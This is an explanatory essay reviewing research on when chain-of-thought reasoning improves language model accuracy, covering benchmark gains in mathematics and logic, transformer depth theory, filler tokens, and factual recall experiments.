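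One problem with the category averages is that all 14 models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, with or without reasoning. Such different models are unlikely to be equally weak at science, so the prompts or the scoring may be at fault. Either way, the lack of a gain on GPQA is not evidence about whether reasoning helps with science questions. Sprague and colleagues count GPQA as mathematical, and without it the average mathematical gain would be about 37 points instead of 28.

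The other problem is that some of the symbolic gains are measured from direct scores below chance. ContextHub's questions are about whether a conclusion is true, false or neither, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On the easier deductive questions, Llama 2 7B's direct answers were right 8.3 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B's 23.3 per cent. Their answers were readable, so the models must have kept choosing a wrong option. Reasoning raised the scores to 47.7 and 50.7 per cent, but part of that gain probably came from correcting this tendency rather than from better logic. BIG-Bench Hard is cleaner evidence for a symbolic gain, with the average over the 14 models rising from 50 to 66 per cent.

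### Are the other gains real?

Reasoning also helps on some tasks outside mathematics and logic, though usually by much less. Sprague and colleagues tested each model on each of the 13 datasets in the knowledge, soft-reasoning and commonsense categories, for a total of 182 comparisons. After a Bonferroni correction, which set the significance threshold at p < 0.00027, 59 of the comparisons showed a significant gain. If reasoning had no effect on these datasets, one would expect fewer than one.

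Of the 59 significant gains, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU Pro, which both contain many mathematical questions. The clearest exceptions were StrategyQA, where ten models improved consistently, and MuSR, where six did.

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts and were designed to reward breaking a question into steps. Reasoning raised scores by about 4 points on average, mostly for models that scored lower when answering directly. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which had the highest direct scores, did slightly worse with reasoning.

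MuSR has three kinds of puzzle. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.8 to 87.6 per cent on murder mysteries and from 45.3 to 67.6 per cent on puzzles about where people think an object is, but barely changed it on puzzles about assigning people to teams. Reasoning lowered accuracy on the team puzzles for ten of the 14 models, though this depended on the prompt. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to reason lowered its accuracy from 66.8 to 65.2 per cent, but when the prompt included a worked example, reasoning raised it from 63.6 to 89.2 per cent. A model may need an example of how to reason about a task before reasoning helps. On most of the other datasets, worked examples made little difference to whether reasoning helped.

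Answer format is another possible explanation. On GSM8K and MATH, the model has to produce an answer, while almost all the datasets outside mathematics are multiple-choice, so the model can recognise the right option or guess it. Sprague and colleagues included two exceptions. On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several passages and give a short answer, reasoning brought no overall gain. On BiGGen Bench, which requires longer responses, writing a plan first helped only mildly. Format can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning also helps a great deal on multiple-choice mathematics. On MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46.8 to 88.4 per cent.

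### The equals sign

Reasoning raised accuracy on MMLU by 2 to 6 points, depending on the model. Sprague and colleagues report that as much as 95 per cent of this gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's output. They conclude that reasoning helps with MMLU's mathematical questions and hardly at all with the rest.

An appendix describes how the researchers found this. They trained a simple classifier to predict which questions a model would get right with reasoning and wrong without it, based on the words and symbols in the question and the reasoning. Through the classifier, they noticed the equals sign, which predicted the result as well as the full classifier did. They then split MMLU and MMLU Pro into questions with and without the sign.

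The 95 per cent figure is close to the top of a wide range. On MMLU, the equals-sign group accounted for 10 per cent of the gain in Llama 2 7B and all of it in Qwen 2 7B, with a median of 62 per cent over the 14 models. On MMLU Pro, where the group is about four times as large, its share of the gain ranged from 51 to 98 per cent, with a median of 89 per cent.

These shares are easier to interpret as average gains within each group. For GPT-4o on MMLU, the equals-sign group contained 10.3 per cent of the questions and contributed 2.4 points of the total gain, so its average gain was 2.4 / 0.103, or 23 points. The other 89.7 per cent of questions contributed 1.8 points, an average gain of 2 points. On MMLU Pro, the average gain was 39 points in the equals-sign group and 1 point in the rest.

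Some of the equals signs come from the model's reasoning, which makes the sign a post-treatment variable. Suppose a model answers a set of business questions correctly 40 per cent of the time without reasoning. With reasoning, it writes an equation in half of its runs, and it is right in 80 per cent of those runs and 40 per cent of the others. Reasoning adds 20 points on every question, but sorting the runs by whether they contain an equals sign gives a gain of 40 points with the sign and none without. It would be wrong to conclude that reasoning doesn't help on the questions without the sign, because they are the same kind of question as those with it.

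Greedy decoding doesn't solve this. The groups stay the same if someone repeats the experiment exactly, but a slightly different prompt might lead the model to write "four times six is 24" and move the question to the other group. The researchers also dropped questions without a readable answer, which again selects questions by the model's response. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU Pro, 13.1 per cent of reasoned answers were unreadable, compared with 1.0 per cent of direct ones. Its gain from reasoning was 6.8 points when unreadable answers counted as wrong and 12.4 points when they were dropped.

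The split only divides each test's total gain between two groups, so it doesn't affect the total. This bias also doesn't affect the results by subject, since each question's subject is set before the model answers. Besides the elementary questions, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 39.6 to 71.5 per cent on high-school mathematics. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 70B gained 24 points each in mathematics, business and chemistry. Sprague and colleagues note that the business questions often involve calculations about money.

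The paper lists only the three subjects with the largest reduction in errors for each model and test, so chance has probably inflated some of these figures. One is medical genetics, where Llama 3.1 70B rose from 93 to 97 per cent on 100 questions, a net change of four questions. But chance cannot explain a gain of 42 points on 378 elementary mathematics questions, where the standard error is about 3 points.

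The paper gives no figures for a split based on the question alone, which would show how well someone could predict the gain before the model reasons. Looking for an equals sign only in the question would be a poor test, since word problems like the one about apples seldom contain one. They would raise the average gain of the group without the sign and make the difference between the groups look smaller. A better test would have a person or another model mark whether each question needs a calculation. Given the results by subject, most of the gain would probably still come from the marked questions, but the gain on the others might be larger than the equals-sign split suggests.

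### Making a plan and carrying it out

To solve a mathematical problem, a model has to work out what to calculate and then calculate it. Sprague and colleagues tested which of these steps benefits from reasoning. In one of their examples, Courtney counted 48 people at an event but overstated the number by 20 per cent. The model has to work out that it should divide 48 by 1.2, and then calculate the answer, 40.

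In two of the five settings, the model answered directly or used ordinary reasoning. In the other three, it first wrote a formal plan, which was a Python program for mathematics or logical statements for logic. It then answered immediately, reasoned through the plan step by step, or passed the plan to an external solver (a Python interpreter for mathematics, a theorem prover for logic). The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B.

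| Setting | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub, deductive | ContextHub, abductive | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 58.9% | 69.5% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| Plan, then reasoning | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then external solver | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 73.9% | 70.0% |

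Ordinary reasoning added 57 points on GSM8K, but writing a plan and then answering immediately added only 3. When an interpreter ran the programs the model wrote, 94.4 per cent of the answers were correct, but the model could not work out the results itself without writing the steps. Most of the gain on GSM8K therefore comes from carrying out the calculation. This fits the theory that a model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down.

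GSM8K-Hard has the same kind of problems as GSM8K but with larger numbers, and there the interpreter beat the model's own reasoning by about 20 points. The researchers call reasoning a poor but universal approximation to a solver, universal in that it still works when the model fails to write a valid plan. On FOLIO, a logic test, the theorem prover had no advantage. It couldn't run 16.7 per cent of Llama's plans, and the researchers replaced the missing answers with random guesses.

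The logic results are less clear than the mathematical ones. On abductive questions, which ask what would explain a conclusion, Llama 3.1 70B did about as well with a plan followed by a direct answer as with ordinary reasoning. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 21.7 per cent when answering directly, 23.9 with ordinary reasoning and 46.9 with the plan. Its direct score was again below chance, though, so the plan may just have stopped the model from choosing the same wrong option.

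The experiment also covers only problems that a solver can handle, so it can't show whether the gains on MuSR's murder mysteries come from carrying out steps or from something else, such as noticing a clue.

### Models trained to reason

All of these results come from prompting models from 2024 or earlier. Training could widen the range of tasks that benefit, because a model may learn useful ways of reasoning that a prompt doesn't bring out. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this in *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025). They had a large Qwen3 model answer the same questions with its thinking mode on and off, producing 1.6 million pairs of answers. They then took small models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters and trained one copy of each on the answers with reasoning and another on those without.

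They compared the copies on 12 tests, half of them mathematical. Reasoning training helped on mathematics, as expected, and also on open-ended tests of reading comprehension and following instructions. On both kinds of test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning came close to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary answers. The gains were smaller and less consistent on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense, where the smallest models did no better with reasoning training.

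A later version of the paper examines when reasoning justifies its extra compute, compared with training a larger ordinary model. It did so only when the task was open-ended and the model had at least 7 billion parameters. The answer format mattered more than whether the task was mathematical. This is consistent with the finding that accuracy rises most in mathematics, since even a large gain may not justify the extra compute.

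Unlike a thinking switch, this comparison changes how the model is trained, so its results combine what the model learned from reasoned answers with the effect of writing them out. When Boizard and colleagues mixed reasoned and ordinary answers in training, models trained on 25 to 50 per cent reasoned answers did better on mathematics than those trained only on ordinary answers, although their responses stayed short. Some of the benefit of reasoning training therefore remains even when the model writes little.

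The "ordinary" answers also contain reasoning when the question is mathematical. In one example from the training data, the ordinary answer works through a limit step by step in 1,417 characters, and the reasoned answer takes 11,225. For mathematics, the experiment therefore compares short working with long working. A comparison with answers that show no working would probably have found a larger gain in mathematics, so the experiment may understate how much mathematics differs from other tasks.

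### Thinking on and off in recent models

Switching thinking on and off in the same model avoids differences in training, but reasoning can still leak into the thinking-off responses. Wang and colleagues found that turning thinking on raised Qwen3-8B's score from 82.9 to 92.8 per cent on problems from MATH and from 47.9 to 59.1 per cent on GPQA. Reasoning can therefore help on graduate-level science, where the earlier experiment found only guessing. However, the model already reasoned in nearly all of its thinking-off responses, so the 11-point gain on GPQA measures the benefit of thinking for about 7,500 tokens instead of 1,400. Many physics and chemistry questions also involve calculation, and the overall score doesn't show whether the model improved on questions that don't.

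Reasoning doesn't help with every symbolic task. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on the characters in a string, such as checking whether it is a palindrome. Gemma4-31B scored almost perfectly on four of these tasks with thinking on or off, and Qwen3.6-27B did worse on palindromes with thinking on. Recent models can do some symbolic tasks without writing any steps, so reasoning can't improve their scores much. Which tasks benefit from reasoning will therefore change as models improve.

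Gains from reasoning remain large on symbolic tasks that are still hard for models. In *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026), models trained to think did better than their ordinary counterparts, often by wide margins, on five tasks that required recalling facts and tracking changes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares five pairs of models from the same families and finds that the thinking version does better on tasks that need extended reasoning but not on pattern-matching tasks.

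Both papers compare models that had different training, which can be misleading. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) first found that reasoning models were about 2 points worse than chat models at emotional support, and concluded that reasoning training did harm. It then turned thinking on and off within the same model in 11 comparisons, found no effect, and withdrew the claim.

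Outside symbolic tasks, switching thinking on has mixed results. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports that thinking helped models recognise fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons. On simpler kinds of sentiment analysis, such as judging product reviews, thinking lowered the score in 36 to 57 per cent of comparisons. The emotion result may be an exception to the rule that reasoning helps mainly with symbolic tasks, since naming an emotion doesn't map onto a formal system. But all 14 comparisons use one dataset, so they are weak evidence about emotion recognition in general.

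Forecasting may be another exception. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested how well models could compare research ideas and predict which would succeed. Thinking raised Qwen3's score by about 5 points, and GPT-5 did better with larger thinking budgets. Llama 3.1, which was not specially trained to reason, fell from 30.0 to 27.4 per cent when prompted to reason. This suggests that some of the older results outside mathematics reflect the limits of prompting. Llama's scores are so low, though, that unusable answers may account for part of the difference.

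In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted how individual people had answered a survey. Thinking changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, but it did change the predictions. It raised the spread of Gemma 4's predictions from 0.83 to 0.93 of the spread in the real responses, and it tended to improve the correlation between predictions and real responses when the models had the most information about each person. Thinking also made predictions between 3 and 21 times slower.

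Reasoning can also help with some parts of a job and hurt others. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus controlled an agent in a simulated environment. Thinking before each action improved planning and perception but lowered success on tasks that needed precise movement.

*Post-Reasoning* (2026) gives the broadest summary by task type, drawing on a test called OptimalThinkingBench. It lists algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games as areas where extra reasoning generally helps. All of these are symbolic. It also lists 72 domains where reasoning brings little or no benefit. The questions in those domains are simple, such as requests for a fact, so the contrast may reflect difficulty as much as subject. Reasoning might still help with hard questions in the same domains.

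Most of this evidence on recent models comes from separate studies, each with its own models and prompts. If thinking helps with emotions in one study and not with survey answers in another, the reason could be the task, the model or the wording of the prompt. Separating these explanations would take an experiment like Sprague and colleagues', with recent models, the same settings for every task, and a check that the direct answers contain no reasoning.

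## Why would writing steps help with computation?

Sprague and colleagues found that most of the gain on word problems comes from carrying out the calculation, not from planning it. The main theoretical explanation is that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it continue from there.

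### Fixed depth

A transformer passes every token of its input through the same stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from earlier positions and transforms it. A layer can use only what lower layers have produced, so layer 20 cannot use a result that first appears in layer 50.

Qwen3-235B, for example, has 94 layers, so the longest chain of dependent operations behind the first token of its response is 94 layers long. A longer question gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but doesn't lengthen this chain. Writing a token does, because the model feeds that token back through all its layers to produce the next one. With 100 tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain grows to about 9,500 layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a measure based on this idea: the length of the longest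 chain of computation between two readable points, such as written tokens.

Experiments on questions that combine two facts suggest that this limit matters in practice. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites work by Biran and colleagues in which models found the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones. Copying a late layer's internal state back into an early layer corrected up to 66 per cent of the models' wrong answers. Writing the first fact down has a similar effect, because it also makes the result available to the early layers.

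### A chain of shuffles

Take five cards in the order A B C D E and a list of shuffles. The shuffle "2 3 1 5 4" puts the second card first, followed by the third, first, fifth and fourth.

| Shuffle | Cards afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 3 1 5 4 | B C A E D |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | D B C A E |
| 1 3 2 5 4 | D C B E A |

A model that writes down the order after each shuffle needs only the latest order and the next shuffle, so each step is equally easy however long the list is. A model that answers directly has to combine all the shuffles within its layers.

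In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the same as guessing a number from one to five. With written steps, the models solved the task well. The steps also gave the models more correct examples to learn from, so the researchers trained another set of models to predict the intermediate results without feeding them back as input. Those models did not learn the task, which suggests that feeding the results back was essential.

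### What transformers can compute in theory

Complexity theorists group problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates, provided the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Counting and adding are in TC⁰. Tracking the order of five cards through a series of shuffles is probably not, though this depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹.

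*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it may write for an input of length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with about log n bits of memory |
| About n | At least everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one pass, including the shuffles |
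| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

A few steps therefore add little. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about ten, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which ten steps would help. Earlier work established the result for no steps, and it still holds. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

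These results are for idealised transformers, whose numerical precision can grow slowly as the text gets longer. To prove what written steps make possible, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that attention, which gathers information from other positions, averages evenly over the tokens it selects and never includes the current one. They allow a slightly more flexible form of normalisation (the rescaling of values between layers) than real models use.

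Li and colleagues instead fix the number of bits per value and round after every operation, as real hardware does. Without steps, such a transformer is even weaker and cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. It can compute anything a circuit with T gates can if it is given T steps. In the proof, the model computes and writes down the output of one gate per step, while the signals that mark each token's position also store the circuit's wiring. This construction may need different weights for each input length.

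### Why the theorems do not identify test questions

These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. Real questions are short, so the theorems don't imply that a particular model needs reasoning for a particular test question. A model could also combine shuffles in pairs and keep pairing the results until one remained. Eight shuffles would then take three rounds, and a thousand would take ten. If each round used four layers, Qwen3-235B's 94 layers would allow 23 rounds, enough for more than eight million shuffles. With the right weights, it could in principle answer without writing steps for any list that fits in a prompt.

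The theorems are also about worst cases. A transformer counts as failing at a problem if it gets even one input wrong, but a model that answers 99 per cent of a test correctly without written steps has little need for them there. Many questions have shortcuts, too. A model can answer 3 × 7 × 0 × 12 without doing each multiplication in turn, because any product that includes zero is zero.

Written steps could also help on easier problems, because the theorems concern which weights could exist, and training may not find them. Deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones is in TC⁰, but it is hard for transformers to learn. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a much more favourable guarantee for learning this task with written steps than without them. Li and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they trained models to add numbers and give the remainder after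 division by seven. That task needs no long chain, and shallow models could do it directly for moderate lengths, but written steps still helped, especially on long inputs.

The theory gives good reason to expect that writing steps helps more as the number of dependent steps in a task grows. Researchers still have to measure how many dependent steps a task must have before a given model needs to write them out.

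### Facts that seldom appear together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) attributes the benefit of writing steps to training data instead of depth. For example, Wikipedia's page on France gives the capital and its page on Paris gives the climate, but few pages connect the two directly. A model trained on such text recalls each fact well but combines them poorly, so it answers a question about the climate of France's capital better if it first writes "the capital of France is Paris".

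In terms of probability, if A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum is over the possible values of B. Suppose B is true 90 per cent of the time when A is, and C is true 90 per cent of the time when B is true and 10 per cent when it is false. Given A, the probability of C is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that has never seen A and C together might say 0.5. If it has learned the two links imperfectly, as 80 and 20 per cent instead of 90 and 10, going through B gives 0.68, which is still much closer to the truth. Prystawski and colleagues prove that going through the intermediate variables always has the lower bias in a simplified model trained only on neighbouring pairs in a chain.

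Researchers trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables, keeping certain pairs of variables from appearing together in training. When each training sample covered a small neighbourhood of linked variables, the models estimated the relationships between these pairs more accurately if they first generated intermediate variables. Generating irrelevant ones did not help. The advantage largely disappeared when each sample covered nearly the whole world. For pairs that had appeared together in training, the models' estimates were almost perfect without intermediate variables.

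The two accounts lead to different predictions. The question about France takes only two steps, well within the depth of a large model, so depth alone gives little reason to expect a benefit from writing them out. Locality would explain a benefit if the training text seldom links the two facts. Both accounts may apply to arithmetic. Unlike 7 × 8, which is very common in training text, 4,817 × 3,926 appears in almost no documents, and computing it takes many dependent steps.

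Locality can't fully explain why written steps help models combine facts, though. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught models invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts without written steps. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. An invented fact cannot have appeared beside the real one in the original training data, so the models must sometimes be able to combine facts they have not seen together. How well a model has learned each fact may also matter.

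### Words or extra computation?

Written reasoning gives a model useful words and extra computation, since the model runs once for every token. Filler tokens, meaningless text placed before the answer, provide only the extra computation. In an early test by Wei and colleagues, a row of dots used as filler did not help.

Filler can't replace written steps in general. Filler tokens are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry intermediate results back to the first layer. They let the model do more computation in parallel but don't add sequential steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve all the problems in TC⁰ and no others.

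Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that this parallel work can still be useful. They trained a four-layer transformer to say whether any three items in a list of digit strings add up to zero in every position, ignoring carried tens. With 12 items, the model scored 100 per cent with dots and 66 per cent without them, close to guessing. The task suits filler because different dots can check different pairs at the same time. But the model learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the work into independent parts. It failed to learn this from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary tests.

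More recent models do gain from filler tokens or repeats of the problem. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and required an immediate numerical answer. Each prompt contained the problem alone, the problem followed by counting from 1 to 300, or the problem stated five times.

| Model | Problem alone | With counting | Stated five times |
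|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9.7% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |

With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 90.6 per cent. Filler added about 6 points, roughly an eighth of the 45 that reasoning added. Even that may overstate how much filler helps with mathematical thinking in general, because the problems involve a lot of arithmetic and Greenblatt's results are consistent with filler helping only with that part. Filler can also reduce accuracy. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53 to 32 per cent, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.

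Brauer and colleagues found a larger gain on short systems of equations, where filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent. In one example, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to find a value calculated from da. Each equation depends on the one before, but the chain is short enough to fit within the model's layers, so the result is consistent with the theory.

The researchers decoded the model's internal states to see when each intermediate value appeared. Without filler dots, the values appeared in order from lower to higher layers at the point where the model answered. With filler, they followed the same order through the layers but were spread across the dots. When the model reasoned in words, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler thus seemed to give the usual single pass more room, while written reasoning divided the problem into separate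 steps. Copying the internal states at the dots from one problem into another changed the answer in 35 per cent of pairs, so the model was using what it had computed there.

Filler can improve a model's answers even when the model isn't using it to work on the question. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 points, which varied with the model, the task and the kind of filler. For Qwen3-235B, every kind of filler helped with counting variables in a piece of code, but none helped with multi-step arithmetic. On a multiplication task, filler still helped when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from attending to the question. The model can't have been multiplying at those positions, so the filler must have helped in another way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

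Researchers can also separate words from computation by comparing shorter and longer versions of the same reasoning. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled many responses from each of 25 models and paired responses to the same question that followed the same plan, with one at least 50% longer than the other. Among 13 reasoning models outside the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the longer responses to MATH problems were 0.5 points less accurate on average. Within that family, they were 1.9 points more accurate. Where longer responses did better, they tended to contain checks, such as putting the answer back into the equation, and not just restatements. The checks arose during the responses and weren't assigned in advance, so they may partly be a sign that a run was already going well.

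Wang and Reid also gave models reasoning texts with every number hidden and asked for the answer. Fuller wording helped on arithmetic tests, but adding the same amount of irrelevant filler did not. This result and the large gap between filler and reasoning in Greenblatt's test suggest that most of the benefit in mathematics comes from what the model writes, and less from extra computation alone.

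### How much models can do without reasoning

Direct answers are also improving quickly. On the competition problems in the table, Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4 by 8 points when given only the problem, a bigger gain than Opus 4.5 got from filler. Greenblatt had to assemble new problems for this test because Opus 4.5 already scored 80 to 90 per cent without reasoning on several well-known sets, including MATH. Its success on those sets was unrelated to the problems' difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised answers.

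Models have also improved at combining facts without writing out steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step questions. Brauer and colleagues note that the three-step figure was 18 per cent without filler.

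*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) measured this progress across 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and AI safety. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and prevented reasoning with benchmark-specific prompts and restrictions on output format. For each question, they estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. A model's time horizon is the estimated human time at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent.

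GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes without reasoning. A second measure of difficulty was the smallest number of reasoning tokens that another model, o3-mini, needed to answer a question correctly. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens half the time.

The time horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 167 to 691 days. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across domains. Adding tasks that need long answers or many actions, where a model has more opportunity to include some working, made little difference to the trend. If the trend continues, the time horizon will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

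The exact lengths are less certain than the direction. Some human times come from trials, but many are estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. Some questions test recall, which could make the horizon too long, because a model can answer without reasoning what a person would need a long search to find. But models trained to reason may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once, which would make the horizon too short. Greenblatt's competition problems give a similar figure. With each problem stated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those that would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes, though those times are also a model's estimates.

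A fixed list of tasks that need reasoning will therefore go out of date. At the measured rate, it would take roughly a year for models that write nothing first to go from mostly failing questions that take a person six minutes to answering about half of them correctly. A list of features, such as the number of dependent steps, should last longer, provided researchers remeasure the cutoff for each new model.

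The list need not get shorter, however, because models that reason have improved faster. Ward and colleagues compare their trend with that of Kwa and colleagues, who found that the time horizon for software tasks with reasoning doubled every 182 days. If both trends continued for two years, the horizon with reasoning would grow 16-fold and the horizon without it about fourfold. Simple calculations would then drop off the list, but a growing range of longer tasks would join it. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks.

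## Where does reasoning help outside mathematics?

Reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic, and the best-tested exception is recall of single facts, such as who wrote a novel. A transformer's limited depth does not obviously explain this exception, because such a question takes a single step. Reasoning also helps on questions that combine several facts and on some puzzles about what people believe. In law, planning and writing, the gains are smaller or harder to interpret.

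### Recalling a single fact

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on and off. Without web search, the models answered 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is [X] married to?" The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode.

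The main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of the n answers to a question are correct, the estimate for that question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a large k shows whether the model can produce the correct answer at all. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, often by more at large k. In the case of Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled.

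Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking lets models produce correct answers that they effectively could not reach without it. But pass@k can make a small item effect look large. If thinking raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the item effect is only 0.9 percentage points, but pass@100 rises from 10 to 63 per cent. The higher pass@100 is useful only to someone who can identify the correct answer among a hundred.

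Gemini 2.5 Flash's ordinary accuracy also rose with thinking on, from 20.6 to 27.9 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 56.9 per cent on EntityQuestions. The questions were nearly the same in both settings. Any reasoning that leaked into the thinking-off answers would have made these gains smaller, so leakage can't explain them.

Breaking questions into steps doesn't explain the gains either, since about 90 per cent of the SimpleQA-Verified questions involve a single step. The researchers compared these simple questions with those labelled as needing reasoning or several steps, and found no sign of a larger gain on the complex ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval for the gain on complex questions included zero. There were few complex questions and the intervals were wide, so the two groups may still differ.

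### The mode, the computation and the words

To find out what produces the gain, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the meaningless phrase "Let me think." and had the model answer again.

| Condition | Text before the answer | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | None | – |
| Thinking on, one dummy phrase | "Let me think." | The mode itself, plus a few tokens |
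| Thinking on, repeated dummy phrase | The phrase, repeated to the length of the original reasoning | Computation |
| Thinking on, normal reasoning | The model's own reasoning | Useful words |

The single dummy phrase controls for the possibility that the model is simply better practised at answering in thinking mode. Repeating the phrase gave better results than writing it once, so the extra computation helped. For example, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame with one dummy phrase but the right year with many. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased with the amount of filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

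Repeated phrases raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. Because the baseline had thinking off, these gains combine the effects of the thinking mode and the extra computation. They account for most of the gain in ordinary accuracy from normal reasoning, at least three-fifths on SimpleQA-Verified and three-quarters on EntityQuestions, even after allowing for the few questions missing from the thinking-on scores. At larger k, however, normal reasoning kept a clear lead over the repeated phrases. In mathematics, filler gives only a small part of the benefit of reasoning.

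To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, the researchers extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning. They removed anything already in the question and any statement that gave away the answer, then gave the model the remaining facts with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. Meaningless text of similar length recovered much less of it, so the facts helped.

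In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it gave a wrong name. When it reasoned, it listed all ten kings and answered correctly. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the prompt contained the list but not the statement that named the tenth king.

The supplied facts could still mention the answer in another context, which may have made it easier to guess. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but remained well above that of the dummy text. Computation and facts can each produce much of the gain alone, so their contributions overlap and don't add up to the total.

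### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model can also invent facts while it reasons. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each recalled fact with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

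This is a correlation, because the researchers observed the false facts and did not insert them. A hard question, or a run that has already gone wrong, can lead to both an invented fact and a wrong answer.

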